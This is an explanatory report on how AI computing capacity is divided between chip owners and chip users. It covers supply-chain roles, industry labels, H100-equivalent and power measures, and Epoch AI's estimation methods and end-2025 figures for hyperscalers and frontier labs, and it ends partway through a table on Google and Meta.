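# Who owns AI computing capacity and who uses it: how the companies are classified

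## The companies between an AI chip and an AI model

AI computing capacity, or compute, is the capacity of specialised chips to do the calculations behind AI models. Developers use it for research (experiments with new methods), training (in which a model learns from data) and inference (in which a finished model answers requests). Most of the world's AI compute comes from graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. Google and Amazon also design their own chips, called TPUs and Trainium respectively.

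Companies that develop AI models often run them on chips that another company bought. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, rent most of their compute from cloud companies, which sell access to their computers over a network. Google owns a very large number of these chips, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, can use only some of them. Saying that a company "has" a million chips can mean that it bought, houses, runs, rents or uses them. The research group Epoch AI keeps separate estimates of who owns chips and who uses them.

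It helps to separate a company from its role in a given deal. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) does this for the whole industry, using more than 13,000 public documents to map a network of about 9,700 organisations. It calls the organisation the actor and its function the role. One actor often holds several roles, and a supplier in one relationship can be a customer in the next. The map has gaps because public documents omit private deals, and it is densest around the large model developers from which the search started.

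### One batch of chips

As a chip vendor, Nvidia designs GPUs, pays a foundry to manufacture them and sells them. The first buyer is often a server maker, which mounts the chips in racks with memory, cooling and network equipment. In its August quarterly report, Nvidia (2026) calls companies that buy straight from it "direct customers" and those that buy through direct customers "indirect customers". Direct customers include server makers and distributors, but also some cloud companies and AI developers.

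This matters because Nvidia assigns its revenue to countries by the headquarters of the direct customer. In the quarter to 26 July 2026, customers headquartered in Taiwan, where many server makers are based, accounted for $27.0 billion of Nvidia's $96.2 billion revenue. Few of those chips were probably for Taiwanese users, judging by the previous year. Nvidia estimates in its *Segment Information* for the fiscal year to January 2026 that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers came from end customers in the United States and Europe.

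The chip owner is the company credited with buying the chips, whether or not it uses them. Epoch AI attributes ownership informally and warns readers not to treat its figures as a record of financial assets. A data-centre developer or outside investors may hold part of the legal title, often through a joint venture or a special purpose vehicle (a company that exists only to hold one asset). The chip owner may also have pledged the chips to lenders as security.

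The racks are then installed in a building. The site owner is the company or group of investors that owns the land and the building, and it may own nothing inside. Oracle leases its data centres, and it has told investors that the "vast majority" of its capital spending goes on computing equipment. A lease can also involve companies other than the landlord and tenant. *Neoclouds*, from the newsletter measuredai, describes a lease in Texas under which the cloud company Nscale is the tenant, Nvidia guarantees the first five years' rent, and Microsoft, the main customer, may step in if Nscale becomes insolvent.

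The operator runs the cluster day to day. Chip owners often do this themselves, but the operator can be from a different country than the site or its funders. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, records ownership structure and operator separately. American companies operated 18% of the projects by number and 48% by value. Among projects with reported AI applications, they operated 27% by number and 56% by value. A count by location would have put all of this capacity outside the United States.

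A renter pays for access to chips it does not own. Some renters are resellers. Microsoft, for example, rents capacity from smaller clouds and rents it out to its own customers. The compute user, at the end of the chain, is the organisation whose research, training or inference runs on the chips. With hosted inference, it is debatable who the user is. The large clouds run models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others for the clouds' own customers, so the lab owns the model, but the cloud company owns the chips and sells the service. Whether these chips count towards the lab's compute depends on the counting rule used.

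The chain does not always run in one direction, and Nvidia can be vendor, renter and compute user for the same chips. In the quarter to July 2026, it began offering some cloud companies a deal in which they buy its hardware and it commits to rent capacity from them, typically for six years. The commitments came to $36 billion. The cloud company may stop supplying Nvidia and sell the capacity to someone who pays more, and Nvidia can use what remains for its own research.

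No single kind of record covers the whole chain, and researchers piece it together from several.

| Role | Usual evidence | What stays unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor | Quarterly accounts | The final buyer |
| Server maker | Its own accounts; vendors' remarks on direct customers | Where the servers go |
| Chip owner | Capital spending in company filings; analysts' estimates of large orders | How much of the spending went on AI chips; joint ownership |
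| Site owner | Land records, building and power permits, leases | Who owns the machines inside |
| Operator | Project announcements, service contracts | Whose work the machines do |
| Renter | Contract announcements, securities filings | How much of the promised capacity is running |
| Reseller | Filings by its suppliers and customers | How much capacity it passes on |
| Compute user | Contracts, reported spending, power capacity | The split between research, training and inference |

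The records also differ in date. Vendors book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server maker. Assembly, shipping and installation come afterwards, and installation alone can take weeks or months. A chip's deployment lag is the time between its recorded sale and its first use in a data centre. When sales are growing fast, this lag makes the number of chips counted from sales noticeably larger than the number in operation.

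### Hyperscalers, neoclouds, labs and states

Most writing on the subject sorts companies by label rather than by role. A *hyperscaler* is one of the largest data-centre companies. A *neocloud* is a newer, smaller cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. CoreWeave is the largest neocloud, and others include Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. A *frontier lab* develops the most capable AI models, either as an independent company (OpenAI, Anthropic) or inside a larger one (Google DeepMind). A *state-linked owner* is a chip owner that a government wholly or partly owns, funds or directs. The remaining groups are enterprises that buy chips for their own use, for instance to keep control of their data, and research bodies such as the US national laboratories.

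These labels are based on different criteria. "Hyperscaler" refers to size, "neocloud" to age and business model, "frontier lab" to purpose, and "state-linked" to who stands behind the owner, so a company can fit two or three of them. Google is a hyperscaler that contains a frontier lab, rents chips to rival labs and designs chips. Meta is a hyperscaler with no cloud division, and it rents some capacity from Google and CoreWeave. State-linked capacity overlaps with the other categories just as much. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for investments that non-US governments support or facilitate, and these made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025. Companies rather than states appear to own most of these projects, and some of those companies are neoclouds.

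Sources disagree about which companies are hyperscalers. Epoch AI counts Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and sometimes Oracle. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, a paper for competition authorities, uses the word only for the cloud businesses of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists nine companies, including Apple and the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. For most of 2025, Nvidia reported the share of its data-centre revenue that came from "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to include Oracle but not Meta. In early 2026 it switched to "hyperscalers", which included Meta. Both shares were around 50%, but they cover different sets of companies.

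The OECD paper instead sorts operators into government-funded facilities, private clusters that a company builds for its own use, and public clouds, where "public" means open to any customer rather than state-owned. This is closer to a classification by role, but the categories can still overlap because the owner of a private cluster may rent it out.

Nvidia splits its data-centre revenue into "Hyperscale", which Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q1 FY2027* describes as the major public clouds and consumer internet platforms, and "AI Clouds, Industrial, & Enterprise", which covers the rest. Nvidia first reported Hyperscale revenue of $37.9 billion for the quarter to April 2026. In August 2026 it moved one company into Hyperscale, citing a change in that company's business model, and revised the figure for the same quarter to $43.1 billion. The reclassification alone raised Hyperscale's share of that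 quarter's data-centre revenue from 50% to 57%.

Nvidia has not named the company. According to Benzinga (2026), the investor Gene Munster believes it is SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now owns the AI developer xAI. Munster estimates that SpaceX accounted for about 3% of Nvidia's revenue in the April quarter, or about $2.4 billion, but the relabelling moved $5.2 billion, so either the identification or the percentage must be wrong. In the latest quarter, to October 2026, Hyperscale brought in $60.1 billion and the other group $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing.

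### Chips, watts and dollars

A count of chips means little when one chip does several times the work of another. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which takes Nvidia's H100 chip as the unit. For each type of chip in a fleet:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of that chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

"8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers in the calculation. For a chip that cannot work at 8 bits, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. A fleet's total is the sum over all its chip types, so a fleet of one million TPUv7s and 500,000 H100s has 1.5 million chips but counts as 2.8 million H100e.

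This formula uses the speeds on the manufacturer's specification sheet. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues use a similar measure, which they define as the advertised theoretical maximum, and caution that it need not match a system's usefulness for large training runs. Chips wait for data when memory is slow. In training, thousands of chips must exchange results continually, so a poor network wastes some of their capacity, as does poor software. The figure also doesn't account for idle hours or for whether the chips are on one campus or many. Two fleets with the same H100e may therefore train a model at quite different speeds. Pilz and colleagues also report their main results at 16-bit precision, where an H100 is about half as fast as at 8-bit, so their totals are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

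Power is the second common measure, and it suits buildings because the industry often states a data centre's capacity in megawatts. IT power is the peak electricity that the computing equipment draws, excluding cooling and other building loads. For example, Nvidia's accounts list OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio at about 4.25 gigawatts of "IT load". IT power is easy to confuse with the rated power of the chips alone, which is lower because servers contain other parts, and with the power of the whole site, which is higher. Epoch AI puts the whole site at roughly twice the chips' rating. Colossus, the cluster that xAI built in Memphis, is consistent with this estimate. Its 200,000 chips at 700 watts each come to 140 megawatts, and Pilz and colleagues give about 300 megawatts for the system.

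Newer chips do more computing per megawatt. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance per watt of leading AI supercomputers rose by a factor of 1.34 a year, or about 2.4 over three years. To convert a site's power into H100e, an analyst therefore has to know or guess which chips it contains.

Spending and revenue figures are the easiest to find but the hardest to convert into computing capacity. The largest companies publish their capital spending but do not report the AI portion separately, and Amazon's total includes warehouses. Hyperscalers also pay less per chip than other buyers, so their share of Nvidia's revenue understates their share of its chips. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that clouds commonly bill AI compute by the GPU-hour, with storage and network charged separately, and that the hyperscalers do not report AI revenue apart from ordinary cloud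 revenue. Revenue can also count the same chips more than once. If a neocloud rents a cluster to Microsoft and Microsoft rents it to a lab, both payments appear as cloud revenue, although the cluster's capacity in H100e is unchanged.

### Who needs to know

Forecasters of AI progress mostly want to know which company uses the computing capacity. Epoch AI (2026) tracks the compute of leading developers because growth in their training runs and research capacity is crucial to improving models. A parent company's total would be misleading, since much of Google's fleet, for example, serves outside customers or other parts of Google. But developers rarely disclose the chips they use, so Epoch AI infers many of its user figures from power and spending, and describes them as substantially uncertain.

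Officials who enforce export controls start with the sale and shipment of physical chips. The buyer, the buyer's headquarters and the location of the chips can all matter to them, but if the chips are rented out, the user may be a different company in a different country from both the buyer and the chips. Pilz and colleagues make the same point about their own country shares, since many of the systems they list are open to remote customers. Competition authorities ask who can offer capacity to whom. Captive use, meaning a company's use of its own chips for its own products, adds no capacity directly to the rental market, though it may reduce the company's need to rent elsewhere.

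Overseeing AI development through compute depends on who can see and stop what the chips are doing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that governments could use compute to monitor AI development, steer resources towards safe and beneficial uses, and enforce prohibitions. Heim and colleagues assign much of the practical work to compute providers, which they define as the legal entities that own and operate data centres. These companies already hold billing records and basic technical data, which would probably let them tell a large training run from inference and estimate its size. They would need access to the customer's code and data to check finer details, such as the training data. Heim and colleagues include companies that use their compute only internally, because a developer could otherwise escape the rules by not classing itself as a customer.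 If the compute is resold, the owner's billing records identify only the reseller, so tracing the lab requires the reseller's records.

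## Epoch AI's estimates of chip owners and chip users

*AI Chip Owners*, a dataset that Epoch AI launched in April 2026, divides the chips sold since 2022 among the companies that bought them. *AI Chip Users*, launched in September 2026, gives the compute available to five leading AI developers. A TPU that Google rents to Anthropic is counted under Google in the first dataset and under Anthropic in the second, so adding a figure from each may count the same chip twice.

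### From revenue to chips

To build the owners dataset, Epoch AI estimates how many chips each designer has sold, then allocates them to buyers. Designers rarely publish unit counts, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales mostly works backwards from revenue. Nvidia splits its data-centre revenue into networking and "compute", and compute has recently made up 80 to 85% of the total. Epoch AI subtracts a few per cent from compute revenue for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip models using Nvidia's remarks to investors, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price. For 2025 it assumes $22,000 to $30,000 for a Hopper-generation chip (the H100 and the similar H200) and $33,000 to $42,000 for the B200, an early chip of the newer Blackwell generation.

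Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare check on the result. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell figure is about 15% too low, perhaps because the assumed prices are too high or because some Blackwell revenue was counted under Hopper. The Hopper figures are close partly because Epoch AI adjusted its model to fit Nvidia's number. According to the *Changelog* (2026) for its sales data, Epoch AI fixed a bug, found that its Hopper count now exceeded Nvidia's, and raised its assumed prices slightly to bring the count down.

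Epoch AI uses different methods for the other designers. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates what Google paid Broadcom and divides that by a chip price calculated from component costs and Broadcom's profit margin. Amazon has disclosed how many Trainium2 chips it deployed. For the Chinese company Huawei, Epoch AI relies on analysts' estimates of chip volume.

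Revisions to these inputs can be large. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its Trainium2 count from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after switching from inferences about data centres to Amazon's own figure. In January, it had raised its estimate of the total computing power of TPUs by 36% but its count of them by only 5%, because it decided that Google had moved to more powerful models sooner than first assumed. So the H100e total can be well off even when the chip count is nearly right.

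### Dividing Nvidia's sales among the hyperscalers

Most of the work in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the owners dataset concerns Nvidia chips, because they make up most of the world's AI compute and go to many buyers. *Methodology* starts with the share of data-centre revenue that Nvidia attributes to its largest customers. That share rose from roughly 45% in the quarter to July 2024 to about 50% in 2025. It stayed there in the quarter to January 2026, even though Nvidia counted Meta in the group for the first time. Meta accounts for more than 10%, so the hyperscalers' combined share must have fallen. Nvidia confirmed that its other customers had led growth that quarter.

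Epoch AI assumes that these percentages include chips bought through server makers. That seems right, because Nvidia sells so much of its hardware through intermediaries that the hyperscalers' direct purchases alone could hardly make up half of its revenue.

Epoch AI splits the total among companies using estimates from Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia. Bloomberg's analysts estimated each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue up to January 2025. Omdia estimated in late 2024 how many Nvidia AI chips each company had bought that year. Epoch AI scales Omdia's counts so that the five companies together make up 45% of Nvidia's revenue, then takes rounded averages of the two sets of estimates. It divides these averages by 0.88 to get shares of data-centre revenue, which was about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. For example, Meta's average of 9.5% of total revenue becomes about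 11% of data-centre revenue.

| Company | Bloomberg: share of Nvidia's total revenue | Omdia: Nvidia AI chips bought in 2024 | Epoch AI: share of data-centre revenue, 2024 | Epoch AI: share of data-centre revenue, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 8% | 9% |
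| Oracle | no estimate | 125,000 | about 5% | 7–8% |

Epoch AI estimated the 2025 column itself because it had no analysts' shares for that year. It based the estimates partly on capital spending. Meta and Microsoft both rely mainly on Nvidia for AI chips, so their capital spending should roughly track their purchases from Nvidia. If Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue had stayed at 11%, the portion of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025. That is implausible, because AI was presumably driving the growth in Meta's spending. A share of 13 to 14% removes the fall, and Epoch AI settled on about 13%.

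I would not lean heavily on this check.

When Epoch AI instead estimated each company's share of Nvidia purchases from its capital spending, it got about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft, below the 13% and 21% it adopted. It considers these results consistent with the analysts' shares and has left a full model for later. Google's spending is even harder to interpret. Google spent about $90 billion in 2025, $18 billion more than Meta, but its TPUs alone cost $12 billion to $13 billion, and the data centres around them probably cost several times that. Google could therefore have bought fewer Nvidia chips than Meta despite spending more overall.

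Nvidia's disclosures also constrained Epoch AI's estimates. According to the analysts' figures, Microsoft, Amazon and Google together made up 37% of data-centre revenue in 2024. Oracle made up less than 8%, so the four clouds came to under 45%. Nvidia reported about 50% for most of 2025, so their combined share must have risen by at least five points. Epoch AI attributed part of the rise to Oracle and part to Amazon and Google.

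Oracle's capital spending rose from about $11 billion in 2024 to about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, roughly half of Meta's. That ratio alone implies that Oracle accounted for about 6% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Epoch AI raised the estimate to 7 or 8% because Oracle leases its buildings and spends most of its money on equipment. At that share, Oracle would have bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first nine months of 2025. By September, about half that amount was running at the campus in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle equips for OpenAI. The estimate is therefore plausible, since Abilene was Oracle's largest project but not its only one.

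For the quarter to January 2026, Epoch AI scaled down the five companies' shares so that they summed to 53%. Over the whole year, the five shares sum to nearly 60%. Without Meta, they sum to 46 or 47%, a little below the 50% that Nvidia reported for most of 2025. The weaker final quarter may explain the gap. The split between Amazon and Google is the least certain part of the estimate. Both expanded their own chip programmes in 2025 and might therefore have bought less from Nvidia, but press reports of large Blackwell orders led Epoch AI to mostly rule out a share of 5% or less for either company.

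### Correcting for discounts

Epoch AI next adjusts for the lower prices that hyperscalers pay. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts their discount at about 5 to 10% of what neoclouds pay for servers. Let *p* be the price that other customers pay, *d* the hyperscalers' discount and *h* their share of the market. The average price of a chip is then:

average price = h × p(1 − d) + (1 − h) × p = p(1 − hd)

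A hyperscaler pays p(1 − d). Dividing the average price by this gives the number of chips it gets per dollar, relative to the average:

relative chips per dollar = (1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d)

With *h* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.05, the factor is 0.975 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.03. With *d* = 0.10, it is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. Microsoft's 21% of revenue becomes about 22% of the chips. The 50% used for *h* is the hyperscalers' share of revenue, although *h* should be their share of chips. Using their share of chips would change the factor only in the third decimal place.

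Epoch AI leaves out the weaker chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, which American hyperscalers have no reason to buy. It assumes hyperscalers otherwise buy the same mix of chips as everyone else. If hyperscalers got new chips earlier than other customers, their share of computing power would be higher than the estimate, though Epoch AI notes that some neoclouds get early access too.

The researchers express the uncertainty by running a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. They report the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that the order of two companies can be fairly certain even when their intervals overlap, because every large buyer's total would rise together if Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI thinks.

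### The largest owners at the end of 2025

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned the most, with about 5 million H100e, or roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs made up almost 4 million of that, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

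| Owner | H100e, end of 2025 | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | about 5 million | Broadcom's TPU revenue; share of Nvidia's revenue |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | Amazon's Trainium2 figure; share of Nvidia's revenue |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | Shares of Nvidia's and AMD's sales |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | Capital spending; one analyst's estimate |
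| Chinese companies | roughly 1 million | Sales of China-market chips; estimates of Huawei's output |
| CoreWeave | about 0.85 million | Reported power capacity |
| xAI | about 0.55 million | Capacity of its data centres |

AMD, Nvidia's American rival in GPUs, matters mainly to the estimates for Meta and Microsoft. Omdia estimated that Meta bought about 50% of the units of AMD's main AI chip in 2024 and Microsoft bought about 30%. Epoch AI treats these shares as high-end figures and extends them to 2025 with wide margins of error. It leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which it says are far fewer than Google's and Amazon's.

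Other Epoch AI pages give lower figures for what looks like the same quantity. In its newsletter, Epoch AI puts the hyperscalers, the same five companies, at about two-thirds of world compute, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. The likely explanation is an error in the owners dataset, which Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records as corrected on 15 April 2026. The dataset had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips under both Oracle and "Other", which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%. Dividing 71% and 63% by 1.05 gives 68% and 60%, which fits the newsletter.

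The methodology page also includes a figure of around 60%, which is the five companies' share of Nvidia compute alone. It leaves out TPUs and Trainium chips, which belonged entirely to Google and Amazon in the 2025 data. The five companies' share of compute across all the chips that Epoch AI tracks is 71%.

### What counts as ownership

Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company, not to the lab that rents them, so OpenAI is not listed among the owners, although it may have used more compute in 2025 than any other lab. At the Abilene campus, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site, Oracle reportedly buys the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI therefore credits the chips to Oracle.

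Where several parties share ownership, Epoch AI picks the company most associated with the project. It assigns all of Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis-area data centre, to xAI, although outside investors own part of it. Epoch AI gives legal title less weight because its stated aim is to describe which companies control the world's compute. But when a cloud company leases a whole cluster to one lab for years, the dataset still assigns the cluster to the cloud company, even though the lab decides what the chips compute. The figures are therefore better read as a record of who bought the chips.

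For most companies, Epoch AI counts chips when the designer records the sale, which can be before the chips are running. For xAI, it mostly counts chips already running, so xAI's total is probably low by comparison. The estimates don't assign an owner to stock that Nvidia had not yet sold or delivered, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

### The "China" and "Other" categories

"China" refers to companies based in mainland China, not to the Chinese government. In this category, Epoch AI counts the chips that Nvidia and AMD adapted to American export rules, such as Nvidia's H800 and H20, and an estimated 10 to 20% of the A100s that Nvidia sold before the first export controls in 2022. It also counts all of Huawei's AI chips, since it found no evidence of large sales abroad. The total is just over 5% of world compute, less than Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta owns individually.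 Epoch AI does not divide it among Chinese companies.

This total excludes two kinds of compute that Chinese companies may use. Capacity rented from foreign clouds counts towards the foreign owner. Smuggled chips have had their own category since 30 April 2026, which readers must switch on to see. Epoch AI assumes that these chips did not come from sales it had credited to the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI.

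"China" in this dataset also doesn't indicate where chips are located. Epoch AI launched a separate dataset on location in October 2026, based on customs records. It shows that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The 72% is close to the hyperscalers' 71% by coincidence, because American hyperscalers own data centres abroad and many other companies own chips in the United States.

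"Other" is the capacity left over after Epoch AI has allocated everything it can. Subtracting the holdings of the owners in the table from a world total of about 20 million H100e leaves a little over 3 million, or about a sixth. Neoclouds other than CoreWeave may own most of it, and many "sovereign AI" projects probably fall here as well. The rest belongs to enterprises and research organisations. For simplicity, the charts also place a few known owners in "Other", including the carmaker Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e for AI training in September 2025.

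Because "Other" is a remainder, errors in the other companies' estimates carry over into it. If Epoch AI has set Microsoft's share of Nvidia's revenue two percentage points too high, "Other" is two points too low. The category is therefore a poor guide to whether small owners' share is growing, since a change of a few points could come from new neoclouds or from a revised estimate for Amazon.

### How Epoch AI estimates use

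The users dataset covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's AI research division) and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines "used" chips as those available to the lab and in working order, and does not estimate how many of them sit idle. Epoch AI excludes compute that a parent company rents to outsiders and tries to exclude the parent's ordinary business, such as choosing which adverts to show. That boundary is hard to draw at Google and Meta, where the same research may serve both a chatbot and an advertising system.

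Epoch AI follows each lab's accounts in deciding whether to count hosted inference. Anthropic pays for this compute and records all the revenue, so Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic includes it. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the compute in its equivalent arrangement with Microsoft and recorded only 20% of the revenue, so the estimate for OpenAI probably excludes it. Including or excluding hosted inference may change either lab's total by 10 to 25%. If the same rule applied to both labs, OpenAI's lead over Anthropic would be larger than in the published figures.

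Epoch AI prefers to start from a lab's power capacity when it has a figure for it. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025. To convert this into H100e, Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year held the same mix of chips that Nvidia had been selling shortly before. In a simplified example from Epoch AI's documentation, a lab adds 100 megawatts in a year when Nvidia sells a million H100s and a million older A100s. Each H100 needs 1,500 watts, including its share of the server's power, and each A100 needs 1,000 watts. The H100s account for 60% of the power sold, so the lab has added 60 megawatts of H100s and 40 megawatts of A100s. Dividing by the watts per chip gives 40,000 of each.

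The main uncertainty is what a disclosed gigawatt figure measures. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power and a 10% chance that it meant the whole site, which would lower the estimate. Anthropic's figure comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors. Epoch AI allows for a larger error in this figure because OpenAI is a rival and may be biased.

**Cloud spending.** The second method converts a lab's spending on rented compute into chips, using the 8,760 hours in a year:

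H100e = annual rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760)

At $2 an hour, a billion dollars a year rents about 57,000 H100e. The inputs are hard to estimate. Press reports give spending for a whole year, while the dataset needs the rate on 31 December, which is much higher for a fast-growing company. Labs also rarely reveal their contract prices. Epoch AI uses this method to estimate Anthropic's compute at the end of 2024 and to check its estimates for OpenAI. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, the method gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power. For the end of 2024, it gives about a third more than the power method, though the intervals overlap.

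**A share of the parent's fleet.** Google and Meta do not publish a power figure for their labs, so Epoch AI starts from what the parent company owns:

lab's compute = chips the parent owns × share in operation × lab's share of those chips

The first term comes from the owners dataset, so any error in Google's share of Nvidia's revenue carries over into the estimate for Google DeepMind. The last term is mostly judgement. Epoch AI puts it at about half for both Google DeepMind and Meta, with wide ranges, and calls the one for Meta "vibe-sy". Epoch AI did not need to estimate this term for SpaceXAI, because it assumes that the lab used all of the Colossus data centres until May 2026. It adds a small amount for chips the lab rented.

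The share of chips in operation depends on the deployment lag, which Epoch AI sets at between half a quarter and two quarters. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts chip designers' cumulative worldwide sales at about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million H100e of that was running at the time if the lag was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two quarters.

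Applying the same lag to every chip also introduces an error. Epoch AI imagines a case in which two-thirds of chips wait a year in storage and the rest go straight into use. If the total sold has tripled over that year, five-ninths of all chips sold are now in use. One-third never waited, and another two-ninths (two-thirds of the one-third sold more than a year ago) have finished waiting. Applying a one-year lag to every chip would give only one-third. Real delays vary less than this, but while sales are growing, applying the slower chips' lag to every chip always gives too low a figure.

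### The five labs at the end of 2025

| Lab | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Main method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Power |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Share of parent's fleet |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Share of parent's fleet |
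| SpaceXAI | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 | Data-centre capacity |

The first four rows come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the documentation gives the same values after rounding. The width of each interval depends largely on the estimation method. The top of the range is 1.3 times the bottom for SpaceXAI, 1.7 times for OpenAI, and at least 2.5 times for the two labs inside larger companies. OpenAI's higher estimate is therefore weak evidence that it had more compute than Google DeepMind, and Epoch AI says only that OpenAI "may have had a narrow lead". Epoch AI is much more confident that Anthropic was behind OpenAI.

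For SpaceXAI, the announcement gives 615,000 H100e, with an interval of 551,000 to 700,000, while the documentation gives 635,000. The two figures seem to come from different versions of the model. In the documented version, the parts of Colossus known to be running supply a fixed 554,000 H100e, so the interval could not start as low as the announcement's does. Other sites and rented chips add about 61,000, which brings the total to 615,000. The documented median is higher than this because the model also allows a one-in-three chance that part of a further cluster was already running. Epoch AI's changelog for the users dataset lists only the initial release of 3 September and does not explain the difference. The documentation describes its results as the "current published model run", so 635,000 is the better figure to cite. The gap is about 3%, well inside either interval.

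The table includes no Chinese labs. Epoch AI says the leading Chinese labs are in principle within the dataset's scope because their models' capabilities are globally competitive, but it started with American labs because it knows that industry better. It believes the five labs in the table had the most compute of any AI developers in 2025 and 2026, but it has not published comparable estimates for Chinese labs. The table also omits the AI divisions of Microsoft and Amazon.

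### Changes since September 2026

Epoch AI's sales data is more current than its estimates of who owns and uses the chips. It updated the sales dataset on 24 November 2026, but *Leading AI companies* still dates the users dataset to 9 September. The published shares for both owners and users are for the end of 2025.

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of TPUs, roughly half the TPU capacity Google had accumulated by the end of 2025. Epoch AI can no longer assume that all of these TPUs belong to Google, because Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of TPUs directly from Broadcom. Epoch AI plans to revisit this assumption for 2026.

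The unit of measurement, H100e, is also limited because it ignores memory and communication between chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of inference capacity that accounts for both. On this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power.

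## Google and Meta, which own chips and run their own labs

At the end of 2025, Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's AI compute, and each ran a frontier lab. By Epoch AI's central estimates, Google owned about three times as much compute as Google DeepMind used, and Meta owned 2.3 times as much as Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) used. Counting a parent company's compute as its lab's would change how the labs rank. Google owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI used, but DeepMind may have used less than OpenAI.

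Google and Meta buy most of their chips and run them themselves, so the chip owner and the operator are usually the same company. Outsiders can't see how each company's management splits the chips among its divisions.

### The uses that compete with the lab

Alphabet, Google's parent company, named four uses for its new AI capacity in its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026): model development at DeepMind, Google Services (which includes Search, YouTube and advertising), Google Cloud's customers, and "Other Bets" such as the driverless-car company Waymo. The cloud customers include rival AI labs, financial firms and carmakers. Meta's capacity is split more simply because it has no cloud division. Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) competes for capacity mainly with recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and adverts people see on Facebook and Instagram.

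In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Sundar Pichai explained how the company allocates its computing capacity. He said it starts with what DeepMind needs for research and training, because everything else depends on its models, and then works from long-range plans for Search, YouTube and Cloud. Cloud revenue would have been higher that quarter if Google had had enough capacity to meet demand.

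This gives DeepMind's research priority but does not show how much capacity it gets. The amount can also change quickly, so a percentage for one date may be wrong a few months later. Google's own divisions mostly use TPUs, and Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors in March that the company moves that capacity to where it is needed. Her team reviews the allocation very frequently, according to Alphabet (2026).

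### From the parent's fleet to the lab's compute

The table shows the steps in Epoch AI's calculation for each lab at the end of 2025, as medians with 90% intervals in brackets. The medians do not multiply or add up exactly because Epoch AI takes each one separately from its simulation.

| Step | Google DeepMind | Meta Superintelligence Labs |
| --- | --- | --- |
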